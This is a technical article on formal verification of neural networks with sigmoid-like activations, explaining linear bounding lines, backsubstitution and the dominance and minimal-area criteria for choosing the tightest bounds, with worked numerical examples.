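# What makes a linear bound on a sigmoid-like activation tightest: single-neuron criteria and the certified bound of the whole network

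## How a network is bounded with two straight lines per neuron

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about a trained neural network for every input in some set. Testing usually can't do this because the set contains far too many inputs to try one at a time. The most common statement to prove is robustness, meaning that no small change to a given image will make a classifier assign it to a different class. Many verifiers prove such statements by replacing each curved function in the network with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it. Each curve has infinitely many such pairs, and the strength of the final proof depends on which pair the verifier picks. Researchers have therefore looked for the "tightest" lines, but they have defined the word in different ways.

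### Networks and the properties to prove

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, specifies a layer by a matrix of weights $W$, a list of constants $b$ (the biases) and an activation function $\sigma$. The $k$-th layer computes

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \sigma(z^{(k)}),$$

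where $h^{(0)}$ is the network's input $x$ and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Each entry of $z^{(k)}$ belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters its activation function. The output layer usually has no activation function, so the outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values plus constants.

The activation functions considered here are the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1; the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from −1 to 1; and the arctangent. All three increase everywhere, and are convex (curve upwards) left of zero and concave (curve downwards) right of it. Functions with this S shape are called "sigmoid-like". The rest of the network is linear, so only the activations make it difficult to bound.

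A robustness property needs an input region. The usual one is a box: all inputs $x$ whose every coordinate lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding coordinate of a given input $x_0$. A classifier has one output per class and assigns an input to the class with the largest output. Let $c$ be the class of $x_0$ and $t$ some other class. The verifier has to show that

$$f(x) = y_c(x) - y_t(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

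If it succeeds for every rival class $t$, the classification cannot change anywhere in the box.

### Why verifiers settle for a bound

The most direct approach is to compute the minimum of $f$ over the box and check its sign. Some algorithms solve this problem exactly for networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, which consists of two straight pieces. But the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a ReLU network of only 300 neurons.

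It is unclear whether a general algorithm exists for exactly verifying networks with sigmoid-like activations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski posed the problem of deciding such statements in the 1950s, and it remains open. For pure sigmoid networks, *Verisig* (2018) shows that the exact problem is decidable for one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

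With a fixed error tolerance in the output, the problem is known to be decidable, but it is again NP-complete. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this tolerant version stays NP-complete even for sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer.

A practical verifier therefore computes something weaker than the minimum of $f$, namely a number that the minimum provably cannot fall below. If that number is positive, the property holds. The simplest method of this kind is interval bound propagation. It carries one interval per neuron from the input forwards, and Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give its step through the linear part of a layer as

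$$l = W^{+}\, l_{\text{prev}} + W^{-}\, u_{\text{prev}} + b, \qquad u = W^{+}\, u_{\text{prev}} + W^{-}\, l_{\text{prev}} + b,$$

where $l_{\text{prev}}$ and $u_{\text{prev}}$ are the lower and upper limits on the layer's inputs, $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. The split is necessary because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest contribution. The activation function is increasing, so it simply maps $[l, u]$ to $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$.

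Among the main methods of bound propagation this is the fastest and the loosest, as Le and colleagues observe, because it discards the correlations between neurons. A very small network is enough to see the effect. Let it have one input $x$ between 0 and 1 (so $x_0 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$), two hidden neurons $h_1 = \tanh(x)$ and $h_2 = \tanh(2x)$, and two outputs $y_1 = 2h_1 + 0.3$ and $y_2 = h_2$. The property is that the first output exceeds the second:

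$$f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3 > 0.$$

It is true; the smallest value of $f$ on the box is 0.3, at $x = 0$. Interval propagation bounds $h_1$ between 0 and 0.762 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.964, which gives only $f \geq 2 \cdot 0 - 0.964 + 0.3 = -0.664$. This bound combines the value of $h_1$ at $x = 0$ with the value of $h_2$ at $x = 1$, and no single input produces both.

### Two lines per neuron

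To preserve the connection between neurons, a verifier can bound each activation by a function of its pre-activation instead of by a constant. Suppose it has already proved that a neuron's pre-activation $z$ lies in the interval $[l, u]$. It then chooses a lower and an upper bounding line with

$$\underline{\alpha} z + \underline{\beta} \;\leq\; \sigma(z) \;\leq\; \overline{\alpha} z + \overline{\beta} \quad \text{for all } z \in [l, u].$$

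CROWN, the verification framework that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, chooses the two lines for an S-shaped curve by where the interval lies relative to zero. If the whole interval lies right of zero, the curve is concave, so any tangent is an upper bound and the chord, the straight line through the curve's two end points, is a lower bound. If the whole interval lies left of zero, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the upper line starts from the left end point of the curve and touches the curve right of zero, at a point found by binary search; the lower line starts from the right end point and touches the curve left of zero. For tanh on $[-1, 1]$, for example, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has the equation $0.816z + 0.055$. If the tangent point for either line falls outside the interval,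 CROWN uses the chord for that line instead.

Several segments on each side could follow the curve more closely than a single line, but the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*). A single line on each side avoids this growth. With exactly two lines per neuron, the verifier can also replace a general linear programming solver with backsubstitution, which takes much less computation and returns the same bound under mild conditions (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*).

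### Backsubstitution

Backsubstitution works from the output back to the input. The difference $f$ is already a linear expression in the activations of the last hidden layer, $f = \sum_i c_i h_i + d$, where $c_i$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to output $c$ minus its weight to output $t$. To bound $f$ from below, the verifier replaces each $h_i$ by one of its two lines, and the sign of $c_i$ settles which. A positive coefficient takes the lower line. A negative coefficient takes the upper line, because $f$ gets smaller as that activation gets larger. Hence

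$$f \;\geq\; \sum_{c_i \geq 0} c_i\,(\underline{\alpha}_i z_i + \underline{\beta}_i) \;+\; \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\,(\overline{\alpha}_i z_i + \overline{\beta}_i) \;+\; d.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the pre-activations $z_i$. Each $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant, so the verifier substitutes $z = Wh + b$, which doesn't loosen the bound, and collects terms. This gives a linear expression in the activations one layer further back, with new coefficients. The verifier chooses lines based on the signs of these coefficients and repeats the process. Collecting terms before checking the signs matters a good deal, because contributions that reach an earlier neuron by different routes can cancel.

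Once the last activation is gone, what remains is an inequality $f(x) \geq a \cdot x + e$ in the input alone. A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner: each coordinate moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the sum. The minimum therefore has a closed form,

$$\min_{x \,\in\, \text{box}} (a \cdot x + e) \;=\; a \cdot x_0 - \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j| + e,$$

and this number is the certified bound. An upper bound on $f$ comes from the same steps with the two kinds of line exchanged and a plus sign in front of $\varepsilon$.

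In the small network above, take the second hidden neuron first. Its pre-activation is $2x$, which ranges over $[0, 2]$, and its coefficient in $f$ is −1, so it needs an upper line. The tangent at the midpoint $z = 1$ will do. The curve has height $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ there and slope $1 - 0.762^2 = 0.420$, which gives the line $0.420z + 0.342$, or $0.840x + 0.342$ in terms of the input. The first neuron has coefficient +2 and needs a lower line; the chord over $[0, 1]$ is $0.762x$, so $2h_1 \geq 1.523x$. Together,

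$$f(x) \;\geq\; 1.523x - (0.840x + 0.342) + 0.3 \;=\; 0.683x - 0.042.$$

The minimum over the box is −0.042, at $x = 0$. This is much better than −0.664, but still not quite enough for a proof.

The improvement depends on subtracting the two outputs before bounding them. If the verifier used the same lines but bounded each output separately, it would get $y_1 \geq 0.3$ and $y_2 \leq 1.182$, hence $f \geq -0.882$, which is worse than interval propagation. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote to the CROWN paper that the last layer's weights can be replaced by the difference of the two rows, so that the verifier bounds the difference between the outputs directly.

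### Where the intervals come from

The verifier needs an interval $[l, u]$ for each neuron's pre-activation before it can draw that neuron's lines. In the first hidden layer, it computes these intervals exactly from the input box. In later layers, it treats each pre-activation as a network output and runs backsubstitution twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper bound, using the lines already drawn in earlier layers. It then draws the lines for the current layer and moves on to the next.

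These repeated passes make the running time grow with the square of the number of layers. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, CROWN needs on the order of $m^2 n^3$ operations. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Because the verifier bounds the layers in order, a line chosen early not only enters the final bound directly but also widens or narrows the intervals of every later layer. Suppose that $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$ in the example were the pre-activation of another tanh neuron instead of a difference of outputs. Its true range is from 0.3 to 0.859. With the midpoint tangent as the upper line for $h_2$, the verifier obtains a lower limit of −0.042. The tangent at $z = 0.5$, which is $0.786z + 0.069$, is an equally valid upper line. With it, the lower bound becomes $-0.050x + 0.231$ and the lower limit rises to 0.181. Similar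 simple lines give an upper limit of 1.05 in both cases.

So the later neuron's input is bounded by either $[-0.042, 1.05]$ or $[0.181, 1.05]$, and its own lines must hold over whichever interval it is. At $z = 0.3$, a value the neuron does take, the tanh curve has height 0.291. The chord lies below the curve there, at 0.262 for the shorter interval and 0.216 for the longer one. The looser line in the first layer therefore makes a line in the second layer looser too, and in a deep network this happens repeatedly.

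### What the answer means

Every replacement in backsubstitution can only lower the expression, so the certified bound never exceeds the true minimum of $f$. A positive bound therefore proves the property, and the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. It is also incomplete, because a zero or negative bound can mean either that the property is false or that the lines are too loose, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The value −0.042 above results from loose lines, since the property does hold.

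Complete verifiers, by contrast, always reach a verdict on the problems they cover, given enough time. Some split the problem into smaller cases and, as Le and colleagues note, often use a fast incomplete method to settle as many of those cases as possible. Better lines can therefore reduce the work these verifiers do too.

Experimenters usually report the certified radius rather than certified bounds for a single box. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the verifier can still prove that the classification does not change. There is no simple formula for it, because a larger box widens the intervals, which changes the lines and therefore the coefficients $a$ and $e$. The verifier instead uses binary search. It picks an $\varepsilon$, recomputes all intervals and lines, and checks whether the certified bound is positive. If so, it tries a larger $\varepsilon$, and if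 not, a smaller one, until the steps are small enough. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found for each class.

Many papers, including both Zhang et al. papers, call this quantity the "certified lower bound" because it lies below the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The gap can be large. In the example, the class changes only when $x$ falls to about −0.67, a perturbation of 1.17, but a verifier using the midpoint tangent already fails at 0.5.

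How much hangs on the choice of line is plain from the second hidden neuron alone. Here are three of its valid upper lines, with everything else in the network held fixed:

| Tangent point | Upper line for $h_2$ | Bound on $f(x)$ | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0$ | $2x$ | $-0.477x + 0.3$ | −0.177 |
| $z = 0.5$ | $1.573x + 0.069$ | $-0.050x + 0.231$ | 0.181 |
| $z = 1$ | $0.840x + 0.342$ | $0.683x - 0.042$ | −0.042 |

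All three lines touch the same curve, but only the middle one proves the property. The CROWN paper acknowledges that many lines outside its recipe are also valid, and says they should ideally be close to the activation function. But the tangent at 0 is the closest of the three near the left end of the interval and the farthest at the right end. Some later verifiers search for good slopes numerically, while most use a fixed rule. Both approaches need a measure of which pair of lines is best.

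## Pointwise tighter lines, and why no single line is tightest

The comparison between bounding lines that needs the fewest assumptions goes point by point. If one upper line runs below another at every pre-activation the neuron can take, it overestimates the activation by less, whatever the input is. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, made this their definition of a tighter line. For two lower lines $\tilde h$ and $\hat h$ on the interval $[l,u]$, they call $\tilde h$ tighter than $\hat h$ if

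$$\tilde h(z) > \hat h(z) \ \text{ for all } z \in (l,u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(z) \leq \sigma(z) \ \text{ for all } z \in [l,u].$$

For upper lines, both inequalities are reversed. The first condition excludes the end points, so the two lines may meet at $l$ or $u$. They cannot meet in between, because two different lines that share an interior point cross there, and each is tighter on one side of the crossing.

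We call this sense "pointwise tighter" to distinguish it from the others. A valid line is dominated if another valid line is pointwise tighter, and undominated otherwise. Lyu and colleagues call an undominated line "tightest" and note that there may be more than one. Their example is the ReLU on an interval that contains zero, where every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is an undominated lower line.

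The relation is therefore only a partial order, so some pairs of lines are unranked. Tangents to a concave curve at two different points $p$ and $q$ are always such a pair. Each tangent lies strictly above the curve except at its own point of contact, so the tangent at $p$ is the lower of the two at $p$ and the higher at $q$. In the small network above, the tangents to tanh at 0.5 and at 1 cross at $z \approx 0.74$, and the tangent at 0.5 is closer to the curve only to the left of that point.

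The three upper lines tried there for the second hidden neuron are all tangents on a concave stretch, so none of them dominates another. A verifier that ranked lines only by dominance could not have ranked the one that proves the property above the other two.

### The best offset for a given slope

Parallel lines, on the other hand, are always comparable. Fix a slope $m$. The line $mz + b$ lies above the activation on the whole interval exactly when $b \geq \sigma(z) - mz$ for every $z$ in $[l,u]$. The smallest offset that satisfies this is

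$$b(m) = \max_{z \in [l,u]} \big(\sigma(z) - mz\big),$$

and any larger offset gives a parallel line that is higher everywhere, hence dominated. For a lower line the best offset is the minimum of the same expression. An upper line has two parameters, but once the slope is settled the offset follows, and only the slope remains to be chosen.

Kern and colleagues built their verifier, SLiR, on this rule. It picks a slope and shifts the line up until it just clears the curve. The maximum can only occur at $l$, at $u$, or at an interior point where the curve itself has slope $m$, so for many activation functions a handful of evaluations is enough. The sigmoid's derivative is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid's value. Setting it equal to $m$ gives a quadratic equation with the solutions

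$$s = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{\tfrac14 - m}, \qquad z = -\log\!\left(\tfrac1s - 1\right),$$

for slopes $0 < m \leq \tfrac14$. The plus sign gives a point right of zero, where $\sigma(z) - mz$ has a local maximum, and the minus sign gives its mirror image left of zero, where it has a local minimum.

For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$ with $m = 0.15$, the point right of zero where $\sigma'(z) = m$ is $z \approx 1.491$. At that point $\sigma(z) - mz$ equals 0.593, and at the left and right ends of the interval it equals 0.419 and 0.581. The offset is the largest of these three values, so the lowest upper line of slope 0.15 is $0.15z + 0.593$.

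Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, reached an equivalent formula by eliminating the tangent point from the two equations that define a tangent. With $t = \cosh^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2m} - 1\big)$, the upper tangent of slope $m$ has the offset

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} - mt,$$

and the lower tangent has the same expression with the sign of $t$ reversed. The formula is differentiable in $m$, which is convenient for a numerical search. It is narrower than the shifting rule, though, because it always returns a tangent to the whole sigmoid. For some slopes that tangent cuts through the curve inside the interval or touches it outside, so Chevalier and colleagues have to confine $m$ to a range computed separately for each neuron. Shifting gives a valid line for any slope at all.

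### Which slopes are worth having

Slopes of 5 and −3 each have a valid $b(m)$, but the resulting lines are poor bounds. The upper convex hull $H$ of the activation determines the range of useful slopes. It is the smallest concave function that lies on or above $\sigma$ over $[l,u]$, and its graph looks like a string pulled taut over the top of the curve. A straight line is concave, so every upper bounding line lies on or above $H$. The slope of $H$ never increases from left to right. Let $a_{\max}$ be its slope at the left end and $a_{\min}$ its slope at the right end.

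Kern and colleagues proved, as their Lemma 1, that any steeper line is dominated. Let $U$ be an upper bounding line with slope $a_{\max} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is an upper bounding line $\hat U$ with slope $a_{\max}$ such that

$$\sigma(z) \leq \hat U(z) < U(z) \quad \text{for all } z \in (l,u].$$

Their proof goes by cases, according to whether and where $U$ touches the hull. A direct argument is shorter. Let $\hat U$ be the line of slope $a_{\max}$ through the left end of the hull, $\hat U(z) = H(l) + a_{\max}(z - l)$. The hull starts at the same height and never climbs faster than $a_{\max}$, so $\hat U \geq H \geq \sigma$ and the new line is valid. The old line starts no lower than the hull, $U(l) \geq H(l)$, and climbs faster:

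$$U(z) \;\geq\; H(l) + (a_{\max} + \varepsilon)(z - l) \;=\; \hat U(z) + \varepsilon(z - l) \;>\; \hat U(z) \quad \text{for } z > l.$$

This completes the proof and also shows that an excessive slope loosens the bound by at least $\varepsilon(z-l)$ at each point $z$. Similarly, a line with slope $a_{\min} - \varepsilon$ is looser than the line of slope $a_{\min}$ through the right end of the hull by at least $\varepsilon(u-z)$. The constant bounds of interval propagation, which are lines of slope zero, are therefore always dominated when the activation is strictly increasing.

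Conversely, every slope between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ is needed. The best line with such a slope touches the curve somewhere. If it touches at an interior point, a pointwise tighter line would pass below the curve there and be invalid. If it touches only at the two ends, it is the chord, and a pointwise tighter line would have to pass through the same two points, making it the same line. If it touches only at one end, say $l$, then its slope is $a_{\max}$. A pointwise tighter line would have to pass through the same end point with a smaller slope, so it would dip below the hull immediately to the right. The undominated upper lines therefore correspond one to one with the slopes in $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$. The same holds for lower lines with the lower hull, the largest convex function below $\sigma$.

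Kern and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by replacing the hull's range with the wider range of the derivative over the interval. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits on 100 images each, using a numerical search over the slopes. On the network with LogLog ($1 - e^{-e^z}$), the one sigmoid-like function among the six activations, the verifier proved robustness for 32 images with the hull's range and 25 with the wider one. The count fell from 86 to 79 for LiSHT and stayed at 76 for Swish. The wider range also contains every undominated line, so these losses come from the search, which had only 20 steps and could use them on dominated lines. The restriction makes verification slower because the verifier recomputes the hulls as the intervals change. The LogLog runs took 4,433 seconds with it and 3,543 without.

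A verifier can therefore discard the slopes outside the range without loosening the bound on a single neuron. Whether a pointwise tighter line also improves the network's bound depends on a further condition.

### The undominated lines of a sigmoid-like function

For an S-shaped activation, the upper hull is a straight segment from the left end $l$ to a point $\hat z$, and it coincides with the curve from $\hat z$ to $u$. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) describes this shape as "secant-then-function" and calls $\hat z$ the tie point. The tie point is $u$ on a convex interval, where the hull is the chord, and $l$ on a concave interval, where the hull is the curve itself.

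The range of slopes can be read off directly. The steepest slope is that of the straight segment, or $\sigma'(l)$ if there is no segment. The shallowest is $\sigma'(u)$, unless the segment runs all the way to $u$, in which case the chord's slope is the only one left. The lower hull has the opposite order, first the curve and then a straight segment ending at $u$. With the inflection point at zero, this gives the following undominated lines:

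| Pre-activation interval | Upper lines | Lower lines |
|---|---|---|
| Convex part, $u \leq 0$ | The chord only | Tangents at any point of $[l,u]$; slopes $\sigma'(l)$ to $\sigma'(u)$ |
| Concave part, $l \geq 0$ | Tangents at any point of $[l,u]$; slopes $\sigma'(u)$ to $\sigma'(l)$ | The chord only |
| Across the inflection, $l < 0 < u$ | If $d < u$: tangents at any point of $[d,u]$; slopes $\sigma'(u)$ to $\sigma'(d)$. Otherwise the chord only | If $e > l$: tangents at any point of $[l,e]$; slopes $\sigma'(l)$ to $\sigma'(e)$. Otherwise the chord only |

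In the last row, $d$ is the point right of zero whose tangent passes through the left end of the curve, $(l, \sigma(l))$, and $e$ is the point left of zero whose tangent passes through the right end, $(u, \sigma(u))$. Lyu and colleagues give the same ranges for sigmoid and tanh. On an interval that crosses the inflection point, CROWN's fixed rule always gives the steepest undominated upper line.

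The chord cannot be the only candidate for both the upper and the lower line, because it would then lie both above and below the curve, and the curve would have to be straight. So at every neuron with an interval of positive length, at least one of the two lines has more than one candidate.

To find $d$, consider the tangent at a trial point $d > 0$ and compare its height above $l$ with the curve's:

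$$g(d) = \sigma(d) - \sigma'(d)(d - l) - \sigma(l).$$

If $g(d)$ is negative, the tangent passes below the left end of the curve and is not a valid upper line. If $g(d)$ is zero or positive, the tangent lies on or above the whole curve, because the concave part lies below any of its tangents and the convex part lies below the line whenever both of its ends do. The derivative $g'(d) = -\sigma''(d)(d-l)$ is positive right of zero, where the curve is concave, so $g$ increases there. The value $g(0)$ is negative because the convex part lies above the tangent at zero, so $g$ changes sign at most once between 0 and $u$.

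The sign of $g(u)$ therefore determines which of the two cases in the table applies. If $g(u) \leq 0$, even the tangent at $u$ does not rise above $\sigma(l)$ at $l$, and the chord is the only undominated upper line. If $g(u) > 0$, there is exactly one root $d$ between 0 and $u$. The condition $g(u) > 0$ holds exactly when the curve at $u$ is shallower than the chord. Chevalier and colleagues use this slope test, but their printed inequality compares inputs where it should compare function values. Taken literally, it would never select the chord, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

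Bisection finds $d$ without a closed formula, halving the bracket at each step. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, explain why this works for the mirror-image problem on the lower hull. The line from the curve's right end to a trial point crosses the graph in one direction if the point is too far right and in the other if it is too far left, so each trial determines which half to keep. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) instead characterises the limiting tangent as the steepest of the secants that start at the curve's left end.

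The search stops with a small bracket around $d$. A tangent at the bracket's left end would cut slightly below the curve at $l$. The tangent at the right end keeps the verifier sound, because $g$ is positive there, and is almost as tight as the tangent at $d$.

### The sigmoid on [−2, 2]

On this interval the sigmoid rises from 0.119 to 0.881. The curve's slope at $z = 2$ is 0.105, less than the chord's slope of 0.190, so a range of tangents can serve as the upper line. Bisection starts from the bracket $[0,2]$. The function $g$ equals −0.084 at 0.5 and 0.022 at 1, so the root lies between 0.5 and 1. The root is $d \approx 0.917$, where the curve has slope 0.204. The admissible slopes for the upper line therefore run from about 0.105 to about 0.204, a range less than half as wide as the sigmoid derivative's full range of 0 to 0.25.

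Five upper lines, each with the best offset for its slope, show the effect:

| Slope $m$ | Offset $b(m)$ | Touches the curve at | Height at −2 | Height at 0 | Height at 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.619 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.619 | 1.119 | Dominated |
| 0.204 | 0.527 | −2 and 0.917 | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.935 | Undominated |
| 0.150 | 0.593 | 1.491 | 0.293 | 0.593 | 0.893 | Undominated |
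| 0.105 | 0.671 | 2 | 0.461 | 0.671 | 0.881 | Undominated |
| 0 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | Dominated |

The lines of slope 0.25 and 0.204 both meet the curve at its left end, but the line of slope 0.204 is lower, and therefore tighter, everywhere else, with a gap of 0.184 at the right end. Likewise, the tangent at 2 is lower than the horizontal line everywhere except at 2, with a gap of 0.420 at the left end. None of the three middle lines is tighter than another across the whole interval. The steepest is exact at −2, the shallowest is exact at 2, and the line of slope 0.15 is the closest of the three to the curve near its own tangent point.

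The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, so the lower lines on this interval are the upper lines rotated 180° about the point $(0, 0.5)$. They have the same slopes, their tangent points run from −2 to −0.917, and each offset is 1 minus the corresponding upper offset. The upper and lower slopes can be chosen independently.

Changing the pre-activation interval changes the range of undominated slopes, and the two endpoints have different effects. Carrasco and Muñoz prove that lowering $u$ does not move the tie point, and that once $u$ reaches it, the hull is just the chord. With $l = -2$ fixed, lowering $u$ from 2 to 1 keeps the steepest upper slope at 0.204 but raises the shallowest from 0.105 to 0.197, which leaves almost no choice of upper slope. At $u = 0.5$, the chord, with slope 0.201, is the only undominated upper line, while the lower slopes still range from 0.105 to 0.246.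 Carrasco and Muñoz also show that raising $l$ moves the tie point to the left. On $[-1,2]$ it is at about 0.488 and the upper slopes range from 0.105 to 0.236, so a slope such as 0.22, which was dominated on $[-2,2]$, is now undominated.

Choosing one line from the range requires another criterion. A common one is to minimize the enclosed area, which on a concave stretch selects the tangent at the midpoint (Zhang et al., 2022). Other verifiers search for the slope, or for the tangent point, as *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does for the sine function.

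## Least area between line and curve

The minimal-area criterion ranks bounding lines by the area they enclose with the activation. For an upper line $h$ on the pre-activation interval $[l,u]$, this area is

$$A(h) = \int_l^u \big(h(z) - \sigma(z)\big)\,dz,$$

and the minimal-area line is the valid upper line with the smallest $A$. For a lower line, the integrand changes sign. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, used this as their definition of an "optimal" line when they built VeriNet, a verifier for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Other papers minimise the area between the upper and the lower line. That leads to the same pair, because the area between the lines is the sum of the two separate areas and the verifier can choose each line independently.

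Any two lines can be compared by area, including pairs that dominance leaves unranked. A line that is pointwise tighter than another always encloses less area, so the minimal-area line is undominated. However, a dominated line can enclose less area than an undominated one. For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$, the dominated line of slope 0.25 encloses an area of 0.477, while the undominated tangent at 2 encloses 0.683.

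### Only the height at the midpoint matters

Write $m = (l+u)/2$ for the midpoint of the interval. The integral of a straight line $h(z) = \alpha z + \beta$ is

$$\int_l^u (\alpha z + \beta)\,dz = \alpha\,\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2} + \beta(u-l) = (u-l)\,h(m),$$

so that

$$A(h) = (u-l)\,h(m) - \int_l^u \sigma(z)\,dz.$$

The last integral is the same for every line, so the upper line with the least area is the valid line with the lowest height at the midpoint. The verifier can find it without computing an integral.

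No valid upper line can pass below the upper hull $H$ at $m$, and a line that touches the hull there has height exactly $H(m)$. So the minimal-area upper line is the one that touches the upper hull at the midpoint. This holds for any activation function. For an S-shaped one, the hull runs straight from the left end of the curve to the point $d$ and then follows the curve, which leaves three possibilities:

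- If the chord is the only undominated upper line, it has the least area.
- If $m \geq d$, the hull coincides with the curve at the midpoint, and the tangent at $m$ has the least area. On a concave stretch this is always so.
- If $m < d < u$, the midpoint lies under the straight part of the hull. The minimal-area line extends that part, so it is the limiting tangent, which starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve at $d$.

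Henriksen and Lomuscio proved the same three cases by calculus. They treat the area as a function of the tangent point $t$ and differentiate it, which gives, after simplification,

$$A'(t) = \sigma''(t)\,(u-l)\,(m-t).$$

Right of the inflection point, $\sigma''$ is negative, so the area shrinks as the tangent point $t$ moves towards $m$ and grows after that. The published formula for the best tangent point, $(u^2-l^2)/(2(u-l))$, simplifies to the midpoint $m$. If the tangent at $m$ would cross the curve, the valid tangent points start at some $d > m$. The area then grows over the whole valid range, so $d$ is the best choice.

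On an interval that crosses the inflection point, the minimal-area lines depend on how asymmetric the interval is. The midpoint tangent is a valid upper line when $u \geq 2d - l$, which for the sigmoid with $l = -2$ means $u \geq 3.83$. The upper and lower lines can't both be midpoint tangents, because the upper one needs a midpoint right of zero and the lower one a midpoint left of zero. If the interval is symmetric about zero, both minimal-area lines are limiting tangents.

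To find $d$, VeriNet uses an iteration instead of bisection. It starts at $z_0 = u$, takes the slope of the secant from the curve's left end to $z_{i-1}$, and moves to the point right of zero where the curve has that slope:

$$\sigma'(z_i) = \frac{\sigma(z_{i-1}) - \sigma(l)}{z_{i-1} - l}.$$

For sigmoid and tanh this equation has a closed solution. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that the points $z_i$ decrease and never pass $d$, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid line. For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$ the iteration gives 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917, the last of which is correct to three decimals. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certified but Private* that the secant has its greatest slope at $d$. The iteration converges quickly because a small error in the point hardly changes the slope near this maximum.

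### The sigmoid on [−2, 2] again

The interval's midpoint is 0, so the least-area upper line is the one that is lowest at $z = 0$. This is the steepest of the undominated upper lines, $0.204z + 0.527$. By symmetry, the least-area lower line is $0.204z + 0.473$.

The two lines are parallel and about 0.055 apart over an interval of length 4, so they enclose an area of about 0.22, half above the curve and half below. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues used this pair, with the lower offset printed as 0.472, in a small network. In that network, a pair that encloses far more area gives a better certified bound.

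### Rules that aim at a small area

The 2018 CROWN paper minimises area explicitly only for the ReLU. When the interval $[l, u]$ contains zero, the lower line is $az$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1, and CROWN sets $a = 1$ if $u \geq |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise. This rule follows from the midpoint formula. The lower line should be as high as possible at the midpoint $m$, where its height is $am$, so the slope should be 1 when $m$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. On two large ReLU networks, CROWN's average certified radii were 19 to 26 percent larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always draws the two lines parallel.

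The CROWN paper does not specify which tangent point to use where an S-shaped activation is concave. Zhong and colleagues, whose CROWN-based system proves a network's robustness without revealing its weights, use the midpoint of the interval. When the interval contains the inflection point, they keep CROWN's limiting tangent even if the midpoint tangent is valid and encloses less area, so their rule minimises area on some intervals but not on others.

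In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) extended linear bounding to convolutional networks. They report certificates up to 260 percent better than CROWN's for general activations and attribute the improvement to more accurate lines. According to *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* (Wu and Zhang, 2021), one difference is that CNN-Cert uses the chord when the interval crosses the inflection point and the chord is a valid bound. CROWN uses a tangent that touches the curve outside the interval, although the CROWN paper mentions the chord as an alternative. This tangent starts from the same end of the curve as the chord but is steeper, so the chord dominates it and leaves a smaller area between line and curve. Lyu and colleagues write that a numerical search over the lines could further tighten both CNN-Cert and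 POPQORN, a 2019 verifier for recurrent networks.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons. VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images, and they think its minimal-area lines are the most likely reason. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lines, because the two verifiers also propagate bounds differently and only DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

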